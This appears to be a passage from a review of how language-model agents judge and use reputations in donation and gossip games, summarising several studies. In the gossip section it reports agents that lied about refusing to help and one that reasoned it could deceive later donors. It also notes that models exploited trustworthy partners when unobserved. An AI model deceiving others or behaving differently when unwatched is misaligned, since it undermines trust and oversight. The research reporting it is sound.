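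Discriminators can resist invasion by agents that help everyone only if the gap in the last column is below c/b, which is 0.2 when b is five times c. Four models meet this condition, but one of them, Llama 2 7B, excuses so many refusals to help good recipients that free riding would be advantageous. Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 give verdicts that would make discriminating evolutionarily stable when reputations are public.

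In most model families, though not Llama or Gemma, the newer or larger model excused refusals of bad recipients more often. The rate rose from 31% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% in GPT-4o, and from 14% in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 62% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of this increase is general leniency, because approval of refusing good recipients also rose, from 3% to 20% in the GPT models and from almost zero to 15% in the Claude models. But it rose less, so the newer models distinguished more sharply between justified and unjustified refusals.

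### How much cooperation the models' verdicts would sustain

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that all take their opinions from one model. Most of the models' rules fall between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, where cooperation averages between 0.5 and 0.75 with public reputations and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, compared with 0.96 under Stern Judging. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a rule that could bring cooperation close to the maximum. There was no cooperation under Llama 2 7B, which rates nearly everybody as good.

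Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 also sustained high cooperation, although neither is close to any of the four named rules. This is because the gap is below the limit for Gemini 1.5 Pro and only just above it for Grok 2, so under both models donors have little or nothing to gain by helping defectors. GPT-4o looks closer to Simple Standing but did worse. Pires and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o sometimes approving when donors refuse to help good recipients. Its gap of 0.31 is also above the limit.

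The ranking reversed when each agent kept its own opinions. With Llama 3.3 70B, cooperation fell almost to zero, because under Stern Judging one disagreement about a recipient produces another about the donor. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgments are close to Image Scoring, sustained moderate cooperation in both settings. When opinions were private, only rules near Image Scoring sustained appreciable cooperation. Newer models therefore tended to be better judges than older ones when a community shared reputations, but worse when it didn't.

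These simulations use the harshest version of the private setting, however, in which two observers' opinions of an agent are related only through the agent's strategy, as if the observers had never watched the same act. Simple Standing performs much better when everyone watches every encounter, so in a community where many agents see the same log, models whose judgments are close to it may do better than the simulations suggest.

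### Names, stakes and what the donor knew

The table's entries are averages, and the verdicts varied with details that aren't part of any assessment rule. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names moved the average entries by up to almost ten percentage points, mostly for donors that refused. Models judged women who refused men more leniently than men who refused women. Observers that see only an agent's number in a registry would avoid this bias.

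Context made a larger difference. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve a refusal to help a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete kind of help, such as money, and stated its cost and benefit than when it only mentioned a problem. The detailed prompts most resemble the donation game, but one of them describes a recipient who needs money to eat, and most people would also hesitate to approve a refusal in that case.

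Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave similar verdicts across names and contexts, while the verdicts of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a lot. The model with the best average rule for public reputations was therefore among the least predictable in individual cases.

The prompts also give the model an opinion of the recipient without stating whether the donor shares it, which could explain part of the blame for refusals. If Alice doesn't know that Omar is bad, his reputation can't be her reason for refusing, and a model that condemns her refusal may be judging sensibly. Under public assessment the donor always knows the recipient's reputation, so a prompt for that setting should state this. Adding one sentence to the templates would show how much of the models' apparent Image Scoring comes from this omission.

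### Prompting a model towards a rule

Pires and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt on four of the models:

- **Universalisation:** consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged by the same reasoning.
- **Empathising:** consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- **Signalling:** consider whether your opinion clearly rewards cooperation and discourages refusal.
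- **Motivation:** consider that your opinion can affect others' choices to help, and that the goal is to maximize cooperation.

The table shows the gap for bad recipients under each prompt. The gap must stay below about 0.2 for donors to keep refusing defectors at b/c = 5.

| Model | No addition | Universalisation | Empathising | Signalling | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
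| Phi-4 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The motivation prompt widened the gap for all four models, moving them towards Image Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed most. Its approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 70% to 44%. Its verdicts without the prompt would have sustained discriminators, but with the prompt, donors would do better to help everyone, including free riders.

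A model told to maximize cooperation moved towards Image Scoring, which is a mistake when reputations are public because it then produces about half as much cooperation as Stern Judging. The error is easy to understand. Image Scoring gives every donor a reason to help in every encounter, so it would seem like the most cooperative rule to someone thinking about one encounter at a time.

If agents keep private opinions, the same move looks right, because Image Scoring was the only rule that held up in the private simulations. But the prompt didn't say whether reputations were public or private, so the models' answers aren't evidence that they understood the private case. A fairer test would describe how reputations spread and check whether the verdicts change.

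Empathising had the most useful effect on any one model. It raised Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad recipient from 53% to 84%, making Phi-4 the only model that a prompt brought within the stable range. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly responded to this or any other addition. Empathising made Llama 3.1 8B harsher, lowering its approval of helping a good recipient from 85% to 43%. Universalisation was even worse for Llama 3.1 8B, which then called almost every donor bad, including those that had helped good recipients. Its tiny gap in the table is therefore not a sign of success.

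None of the four additions stated a rule. An operator that wants Simple Standing can apply it directly instead of relying on a general appeal to lead the model to it. The operator can ask the model only whether the donor helped, look up the recipient's reputation, and take the verdict from a table with four entries. The model's own moral leanings then affect the result only when it is unclear whether the donor helped.

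### Judging members of a group

Agents often work in groups, where a contribution benefits good and bad partners alike. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Ming Wei and colleagues worked out which rules sustain cooperation in these groups, then tested two newer models against those rules.

In the main case, three agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied and split equally among all three. If the pot is doubled and everyone pays, each agent gains 1. If one agent free rides, it gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each. Refusing to contribute is the only way to punish a free rider, and it also hurts any honest partner in the group.

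An assessment rule for this game has twelve entries, one for each combination of the agent's own reputation (good or bad), the number of good partners (two, one or none) and the action. An action rule has six entries. Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 (2¹⁸) pairs of assessment and action rules with error rates of 2%. When contributions doubled, 656 pairs were both cooperative and evolutionarily stable. When contributions grew by 10%, 128 pairs met both conditions, and when they grew by 2%, 24 did.

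All 128 rules share five entries, which the paper sums up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". When both partners are good, an agent becomes good by contributing and bad by refusing, whatever its own reputation. A good agent that refuses when exactly one partner is bad stays good. The other seven entries can be either good or bad.

A rule that let agents stop contributing only when both partners are bad would be a natural extension of the two-player rules, and it would almost never apply to a lone free rider in an honest population. The free rider nearly always meets two good partners, and each of them sees one good partner and one bad one. This is a reason to let agents stop contributing because of one bad partner, even though that may seem excessive.

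This strictness makes mistakes reduce payoffs more than they do in pairs. If an agent gets a bad reputation by mistake, both of its partners withhold their contributions in its next round. If its own contribution fails to arrive, the group loses three contributions, that one and the two its partners then withhold. If each error occurs 2% of the time, payoffs fall by roughly 3 × 2% + 2 × 2% = 10%.

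In groups, unlike in pairs, the level at which reputations settle can depend on where they start. Under 12 of the 128 rules, a population that begins with too few good agents ends up with almost everyone bad, because a bad agent can recover only in groups with enough good agents, which are too rare. Wei and colleagues found that this happened only when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations far more often than good ones.

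### Two newer models and the group rule

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all twelve cases, 50 times each. They called the two actions X and Y, so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the verdict, and asked whether the action was acceptable. There were three versions of the prompt:

1. The basic prompt described the game, the reputations and the action.
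2. The "leading eight" prompt added what successful two-player rules have in common, including that a good agent may refuse a bad recipient. It offered this as inspiration only.
3. The "moral information" prompt said that the aim was to find rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that refusing to contribute can be acceptable as a sanction.

Under the basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every case, much as Image Scoring does. Under the two longer prompts, they approved more often of refusing bad partners and less often of helping them, especially when both partners were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of refusing in a minority of cases. Results were similar when the prompts used the words "cooperate" and "defect".

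Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving. This is true of how the models judge free riders, but they are too harsh on agents who refuse to support free riders, and this harshness is what breaks the rule. Whether a good agent may refuse is one of the five fixed entries, while the seven free entries include whether an agent should be praised for contributing alongside one bad partner.

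The longer prompts helped, which suggests that background knowledge can move a model away from Image Scoring. They also worked better than the motivation prompt, which called for cooperation without mentioning that a refusal could be justified. The models still erred by excusing refusals mainly when everyone else was bad, which Wei and colleagues themselves call the intuitive extension of the two-player rules. The group rule is hard to guess, so an observer would have to be told it explicitly.

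### Expecting punishment

A donor's choice depends on the verdict it expects from observers as well as the verdict they give. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how observers react when somebody breaks a social norm. They took 450 everyday situations, such as a colleague taking credit for another's work, from a dataset based on Reddit posts. They then collected predictions from 871 human raters and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

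People predicted that observers would do nothing in 22% of cases when close to the offender, 38% when acquaintances and 60% when strangers. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people predicted none, and their predictions were least accurate for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint.

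In the donation game, an agent that overestimates how readily others condemn a refusal may donate to a defector to avoid condemnation, even in a community that would have excused the refusal. This would benefit free riders. It is a conjecture, because Rai and colleagues didn't test refusals to help a defector, and their raters were judging American social life.

In the punishment games of *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply as soon as a split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about the same as splits became more unfair. As with the Image Scoring verdicts, the models seem to have responded to the type of act, with little regard for the circumstances.

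*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish both cheats and those who let cheats go unpunished. In two of ten runs with prompts that made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished for it, which is the group's equivalent of condemning justified refusals.

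### From verdicts to conduct

The 21 models in the main study date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have successors. Evidence on more recent models comes mainly from how they use reputations as players. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) studied 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points among their peers for ten rounds. They then made separate decisions in which they could also keep points.

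Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models acted as discriminators, giving almost none of their ten points to a member of their own group after learning that it had been caught cheating. *SODE* (2026) likewise found that models cooperate more with partners that have high public scores, and that reasoning models do so more selectively.

Chen's experiment also hints at second-order judgement. Agents on most models reported feeling less attached to the group when its other members excused the cheat, and on the stronger models attachment recovered when those members condemned the cheat. This resembles Stern Judging's disapproval of those who support defectors. But the questionnaire measured attitudes to the group as a whole, and nobody gained or lost a reputation by helping the cheat.

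The same experiment suggests that a model's rule may depend on how other agents judge. Agents could give up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. Once the group had excused the cheat, the share that did so fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. Chen found more generally that most agents copied the behaviour they had observed. The verdict a model gives when prompted in isolation may therefore change after it sees other agents excuse or condemn the same act.

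Another reason for caution in predicting conduct from verdicts is the judgement-action gap, which *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines as the difference between what a model calls right when asked about somebody else and what it does as an agent in that position. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gap widens sharply when models act autonomously, and that models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when goals conflict. The gap is a serious problem for a donor, which may approve of refusing defectors but still help one, or approve of helping but still refuse. It matters less for a neutral observer, which only gives verdicts, but an observer that competes with the agent it is judging also has a stake in the verdict. Experiments with whole populations examine how agents behave when their own payoffs are at stake.

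### One judge or several

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same model and accepts its answer. A shared judge can make observers agree only if they all give it the same information, but the paper's prompts include the observer's own opinion of the recipient. If two agents disagree about Omar, they would describe the case differently, and a model whose judgments are close to Stern Judging would tend to give them opposite verdicts on Alice. Differences in wording could also lead to different verdicts. A community that wants public reputations should ask the model once per encounter, with the recipient's published reputation in the prompt, and publish the answer.

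Agents that consult different models can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one observer uses Llama 3.3 70B, another uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both think the recipient is bad. If the donor refuses to help, the first observer approves in 83% of cases and the second in 14%, so if they judge the same cases, they must disagree on at least 69% of them. If the donor helps, the approval rates are 27% and 96%, and the minimum disagreement is again 69%. The observers would hardly ever disagree when the recipient is good, so a trial among honest agents might not reveal the problem until free riders arrived.

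Standard models of public reputation don't cover this situation. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* points out that they usually assume everyone follows the same norm, because observers with different norms can't share an agent's reputation. A market in which each vendor's agents consult that vendor's model is closer to the gossip groups of Kessinger and colleagues. Members of each group share their opinions of everyone, but different groups may follow different rules.

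Upgrading a model can have the same effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku excuses 14% of refusals to help a bad recipient, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet excuses 62%. If only half of a community upgrades from Haiku to Sonnet, the two halves will disagree about at least 48% of such refusals.

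## Whether populations of AI agents keep cooperating or are exploited

Experiments show that reputations can sustain cooperation among AI agents that play the donation game for their own payoffs. It is less clear how well these agents resist free riders, since a population may cooperate only because no agent has tried to exploit it. Here, a population is exploitable if an agent that always refuses to donate earns more than the other members.

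### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models with a gossip system called ALIGN. Each group had nine agents running on the same model, with b = 5 and c = 1. Over 36 rounds, every pair met once, and each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times. The researchers prompted the agents to maximize their own long-term payoff and, in the main version, told them that the game would continue indefinitely.

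Without gossip, only the donor and the recipient knew what the donor had done. With gossip, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read the full log. The agents received no assessment rule, but they didn't have to invent the idea of a reputation. They were told in their prompts that messages might affect how others treated a donor, and recipients were asked to judge whether the donor was trustworthy.

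The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. In the two signal columns, recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Signal without agreed meaning | Signal with agreed meaning | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% | 0% |
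| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, six of which never helped without it. To check why they helped, the last column shows how often they did so when everyone knew which round was the last. A donor has nothing to gain from a good reputation in the last round and should refuse. Since donors will refuse then anyway, a good reputation is no use in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. The first four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, almost never helped in this version. GPT-4o Mini helped 96% of the time, so its 99% in the main game is weak evidence that reputations gave it a reason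 to help.

Changing how much agents valued future payoffs produced the same contrast. In theory, agents cooperate only if they value a payoff one round later at no less than c/b (here 20%) of its immediate value. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped when the prompt set this value at 10%, helped 80% of the time at 50%, and always helped at 99%. GPT-4o Mini always helped at 10%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do, and are not less cooperative.

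Some of the other results depend heavily on the prompt. In the main experiments, agents also got a short explanation of how to look for an equilibrium. Without it, five models behaved much as before, but Llama 4 Maverick fell to 58% and Kimi K2 to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose to 91%. When agents couldn't keep reflections on earlier rounds, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped helping altogether.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying low quality, and buyers could publish reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, sellers chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. With GPT-4o Mini, the rate rose only from zero to 13%. These reviews closely resemble a first-order rule, since they report what the seller did and depend little on the buyer's own standing.

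### What a message has to contain

Replacing gossip with a 0 or a 1 sharply reduced cooperation for most models when nobody had told the agents what the numbers meant. Donors running on o4-mini reasoned that a signal without an agreed meaning couldn't earn them anything. Once the prompt stated that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning, o4-mini's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 99%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace language, because four models cooperated less with an agreed binary signal than with gossip. However, none of these four differences is larger than about 1.2 times its standard error, so five runs are too few to establish that gossip worked better for these models. The other four models did at least as well with the binary signal. This is good news for designers, since the classical rules need only two labels. But agents that agree 1 means good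 can still disagree about which acts deserve a 1, such as a donor's refusal to help a defector.

Gossip was less reliable when donors could publish their own account alongside the recipient's. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still always helped and always told the truth, but cooperation fell from 69% to zero with Qwen3, from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 73% to 22% with Kimi K2. Llama agents helped in 15% of rounds and reported their action truthfully in only 15%, which suggests that they falsely claimed to have helped nearly every time they refused. One Qwen agent reasoned that it could refuse and say that it had cooperated, because later donors would be unsure whom to believe.

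Believing such a lie is a perception error in the theory, which predicts that cooperation can survive many such errors if b is five times c. These three models stopped cooperating much sooner, apparently because they expected the lie to work, but it lowered their long-term payoffs.

### A silent defector and two liars

No agent in the main experiments was included specifically to free ride. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues added a "greedy" agent that always refused to help and never published a message. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated.

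This test measured help rather than earnings, but the payoffs determine how much help would let a defector exploit the population. Suppose the other eight agents always help one another, and the defector gets help in a share x of its turns as recipient. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the defector earns 5x on average. Each of the others meets it in one encounter out of eight, so they earn 3.5 − x/8 on average. The defector earns more than they do if x is above about 68%, which means getting help in at least three of its four turns as recipient. A short game makes defectors look more successful than they would be later, because donors help them before their record is known.

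Only the recipient reports on a donor, so the greedy agent's silence also meant that no other agent heard when a donor refused it. Donors could refuse it without changing their reputations, as they could under Staying. The test shows that these agents can identify a defector and stop helping it, but they never had to answer the hardest question about assessment, which is whether to excuse another agent for refusing a defector.

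The second test comes closer, with two attackers that always refused to cooperate, praised each other and published false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, so those populations were not exploitable. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing public reports with their own experience and discounting criticism they had reason to doubt.

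If a known defector complains that another agent refused to help it, ignoring the complaint protects the refuser's reputation just as excusing the refusal would. But a judging agent may ignore the complaint only because it distrusts the defector. If an honest bystander had reported the same refusal, the refuser's reputation might still have suffered.

### Do gossiping agents excuse refusals?

In a version of the game where both partners acted at once, reasoning models responded to refusals with criticism, complaint or mockery 43% of the time, and chat models did so 38% of the time. These figures combine refusals of defectors with refusals of cooperative agents, so they don't show whether the models responded differently to the two.

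The strategy in the mathematical proof for the gossip game treats refusing to help a defector like any other refusal. Under it, a donor helps any recipient that nobody has ever reported for refusing, and refuses all others forever. Recipients truthfully report what the donor did, so an agent that refuses a defector is reported too, and nobody helps it again. This is Image Scoring without any way to regain a good reputation.

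The strategy fails for the reason Image Scoring does. Take a donor with a clean record that meets a reported defector. If it refuses, as the strategy requires, it gets no more help. If it pays c and helps, it keeps its record and can expect to receive help and give it in alternate turns. Where γ is the value of a payoff one round later, this is worth

(γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

if its later partners are all in good standing. With γ = 0.99, b = 5 and c = 1, the total is about 198, while refusing brings nothing. A self-interested donor would therefore help the defector, so the threat to refuse defectors isn't credible. The proof compares helping and refusing only as if the recipient's record were clean. Excusing refusals of reported defectors, as Simple Standing does, would remove the donor's reason to help them.

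The proof for games in which everyone sees every action uses a harsher strategy to avoid the problem. Once any agent refuses, all agents refuse everyone forever. After that, no agent has a good reputation to protect by helping a defector, but a single failed payment would end all cooperation.

### Strategies that evolve over generations

In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) gave donors better information about whether a refusal was justified. They studied groups of twelve agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because the agents wrote down their strategies.

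Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient got double the amount. The donor saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on up to three rounds back. The donor could therefore tell whether a recipient that gave little had been dealing with a stingy partner. After each game the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This went on for ten generations. Nobody supplied an assessment rule or introduced free riders, although any agent could give little.

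Claude agents became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini agents changed little on average, and GPT-4o agents became less cooperative. In the most successful run for each model, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. More generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. In the conference version, also titled *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) conclude that the GPT-4o population was not robust to free riding.

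Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50% to 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection.

It is unclear whether the agents discovered something like Simple Standing. They seem to have used the information about earlier partners, because when donors could see only one round back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer record may allow more complex norms, or that donors may simply learn from it how generous the population is.

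One published strategy supports the second explanation. A Claude agent from the tenth generation gave 62% in the first round. After that, it took a weighted average of the three gifts it could see, with weights of 76%, 19% and 5%, and added 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. The table shows what it would give in four cases, assuming the oldest of the three gifts was 50%.

| The recipient last gave | Its partner had previously given | The Claude agent gives |
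|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 80% | 10% | 84% |

Under Simple Standing, a recipient that gave little to a stingy partner should do better than one that gave little to a generous partner. Here, a recipient that met a stingy partner does worse whether it gave a lot or a little, which is closer to Shunning than to any rule that excuses justified refusals. The published GPT-4o strategy from the same generation also lowers donations if any donor in the chain gave little. These are only two agents, but they show that agents can use second-order information badly.

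The Claude strategy also has a separate rule for recipients that gave less than 24%. One that gave nothing still gets a quarter of the donor's holdings. If everyone else followed this strategy for 12 rounds, an agent that never gave anything would end with about 5,400 units on average, compared with 9,700 for the others, so the population would not be exploitable by the definition used here. But an agent that always gave half would end with about 11,600, because it would keep far more of its own holdings and still receive about 78% of a typical donor's, not much less than the 89% that the most generous agents receive. Long reputation scales have the same weakness.

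### Punishing defectors

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to remove twice as much from a recipient. With this option, average holdings were higher among Claude agents and lower among Gemini agents. Gemini agents punished recipients in 14% of encounters, but Claude agents did so in only 0.06%, so punishment itself can hardly explain the Claude agents' higher holdings. Either the threat of punishment was enough to raise them, or the five runs with this option happened to go better.

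Punishment can also work against cooperation. In two runs by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents punished those who had punished cheating. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the researchers think the agents did this because they saw punishing cheaters as disrupting order. An assessment rule that judges acts by whether they cause conflict would also condemn justified refusals. Those runs used extreme prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

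### Reacting to a score

*SODE* tests only how an agent reacts to a stranger's score. Five small open-weight models each played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners choose at once and defecting always gives a player the better result in that round. The models saw an opponent's public score, which ran from −5 to 5 and followed Image Scoring, and a short history that matched it. Each opponent was just a preset score and history, so no population could form or collapse.

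Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring opponents 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. For instruction-tuned models, which follow requests without extended reasoning, the difference was 37 points. Half of the prompts included a statement that the model's own choice would be public and would change its score. This statement raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned ones.

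The models therefore act as discriminators to some extent, and being seen affects their behaviour somewhat. They refused low scorers more often even though Image Scoring, the rule that produced the scores, counts such refusals against an agent. Their behaviour thus fits a rule that excuses justified refusals better than it fits Image Scoring.

In private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with a score of 5 than against those with a score of 4. *SODE* interprets this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out.

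Agents can also maintain reputation scores themselves. Zhu and colleagues mention RepuNet, a 2025 system by Ren and colleagues in which language-model agents update explicit scores. Zhu's group objects that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it doesn't show that self-interested agents would begin to cooperate on their own.

### Agents that learn from rewards

Language models learn about reputation and reciprocity from text before they play. An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards, has to learn how useful a reputation is.

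This is hard because the reward arrives by a roundabout route. An agent helps, the recipient rates it, the rating changes its reputation, and a later donor gives more as a result. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, let agents give any amount from 0 to 1 and let recipients publish a rating from 0 to 1. Their learner watches public behaviour, builds models of how the other agents act and rate, and uses these to calculate how each of its own choices will affect its future rewards. For a single later donor, the net gain from giving slightly more is

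b × (change in the donor's gift per unit of reputation) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in rating per unit given) − c.

The full method sums these effects over all later encounters, including effects that pass through other agents' reputations. If a rating fully determines the agent's reputation and the next donor helps only agents in good standing, the formula reduces to the stability condition for public reputations.

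Lin and colleagues trained one learner at a time against opponents with fixed behaviour. In the main test, one opponent always refused, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner developed rules for both acting and rating, and reached 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Learners trained with standard methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

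Lin and colleagues designed the cooperative opponent so that the learner had to raise that opponent's reputation to get more from it. The learner therefore rated others according to what it would gain from doing so, which is not a norm in the usual sense. When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference and it gave every donor the same rating, but it still distinguished between recipients when deciding how much to give.

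If all agents learned to give everyone the same rating, ratings would contain no information and agents would have no reputations to act on. An agent that never meets the donor again gains nothing from judging it carefully. Zhu and colleagues' proof relies on the same lack of incentive, since a recipient in it reports truthfully only because the report does not affect its own payoff. Training for individual reward can teach agents to respond to an assessment rule, but somebody may therefore have to supply the rule or reward agents for judging.

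Lin and colleagues also tested their learner against two opponents that used Stern Judging. In populations of 5 to 30 agents, it earned 93% to 95% of the reference payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with two actions, it learned to defect against partners in good standing to get the highest payoff. Stern Judging didn't prevent the learner from taking advantage of its opponents, though this doesn't establish that it earned more than they did.

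### Learning under a prescribed rule

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, trained whole populations under rules fixed in advance. Their agents used Q-learning, estimating the long-term value of each action in each situation and usually picking the one with the highest estimate. Reputations were public, and agents saw a partner's reputation with probability q. All agents began as defectors, but none was programmed to stay one.

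In one simulation, 100 agents lived under Image Scoring with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9. They learned to help good recipients, and the average over 100 runs moved from universal refusal to discrimination. Helping a good recipient pays if

γ × q × b > c.

This matches Kim and Murase's condition for missing reputations, except that it also includes the value of the future. The result doesn't show that Image Scoring works, because agents in this simulation had to refuse bad recipients and could learn only whether to help good ones. If they could choose how to treat bad recipients, then by the same inequality they would help them too.

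The leading eight don't need this restriction. Geng and colleagues show that agents that learn from their own rewards can sustain all eight norms if γ is greater than c/b and the agents nearly always see reputations. In simulations, populations of defectors could learn each norm. This extends the classical result, which was for agents that copy successful strategies. The study doesn't test private opinions, and its agents didn't choose the assessment rules.

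Cooperation is hard to reach when every agent starts by refusing. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners with public reputations started cooperating only if the population included agents with fixed strategies or the learners got an extra reward. Geng and colleagues' agents valued the next payoff at 99.9% of an immediate one. They also learned from small samples of encounters, and the resulting chance fluctuations helped them escape mutual refusal.

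### Can payoffs predict the norm?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told or trained the agents to maximize a specified score. *In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that the outcomes then follow largely from the payoffs, so the experiments can't show which norms agents would form outside the laboratory. A purchasing agent might have instructions to get a good deal and training that inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim comes with a score, so nobody can predict from a payoff table which norms such agents will develop.

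The results support the conclusion, but they also show that knowing the payoffs is not enough to predict how agents will behave. Claude's five runs had identical payoffs and ended very differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that everyone refusing to cooperate is an equilibrium even with gossip, so rational agents could settle on either cooperation or refusal. GPT-4o Mini helped in games where it had no payoff-based reason to.

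*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes tests that distinguish between these cases. One is to remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and see whether the behaviour stops. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner passes this test, since its cooperation disappeared without gossip. GPT-4o Mini largely fails it in the version where both partners act at once. It cooperated 91% of the time without gossip and 95% with it, so gossip did little to maintain its cooperation. The paper calls such habits emulated regularities, which a model picks up from records of human communities that enforced them. A free rider could exploit such a population, because the agents would keep helping partners with bad reputations.

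Payoffs can still rule out norms, though they are a better guide to which norms could last than to which of those will appear. Reasoning models stopped cooperating when future payoffs counted for too little, and Geng and colleagues' inequality identifies cases where learners can't sustain discrimination.

A second test is to run the same population many times and see whether it settles on different norms. Most of the language-model populations in these experiments had only five to twelve members, which limits what this test can show. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a study by Flint and colleagues in which agents had to agree on one of two words. Small populations could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A norm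 that seems to arise by chance among twelve agents might therefore be inevitable in a large market.

For agents already in use, the paper suggests reconstructing a past situation from logs and replaying it with one thing changed. To answer the question that the gossip experiments leave open, an operator could replay a refusal twice, once with a good record for the recipient and once with a bad one, and check whether other agents' later treatment of the refuser differs between the two replays.
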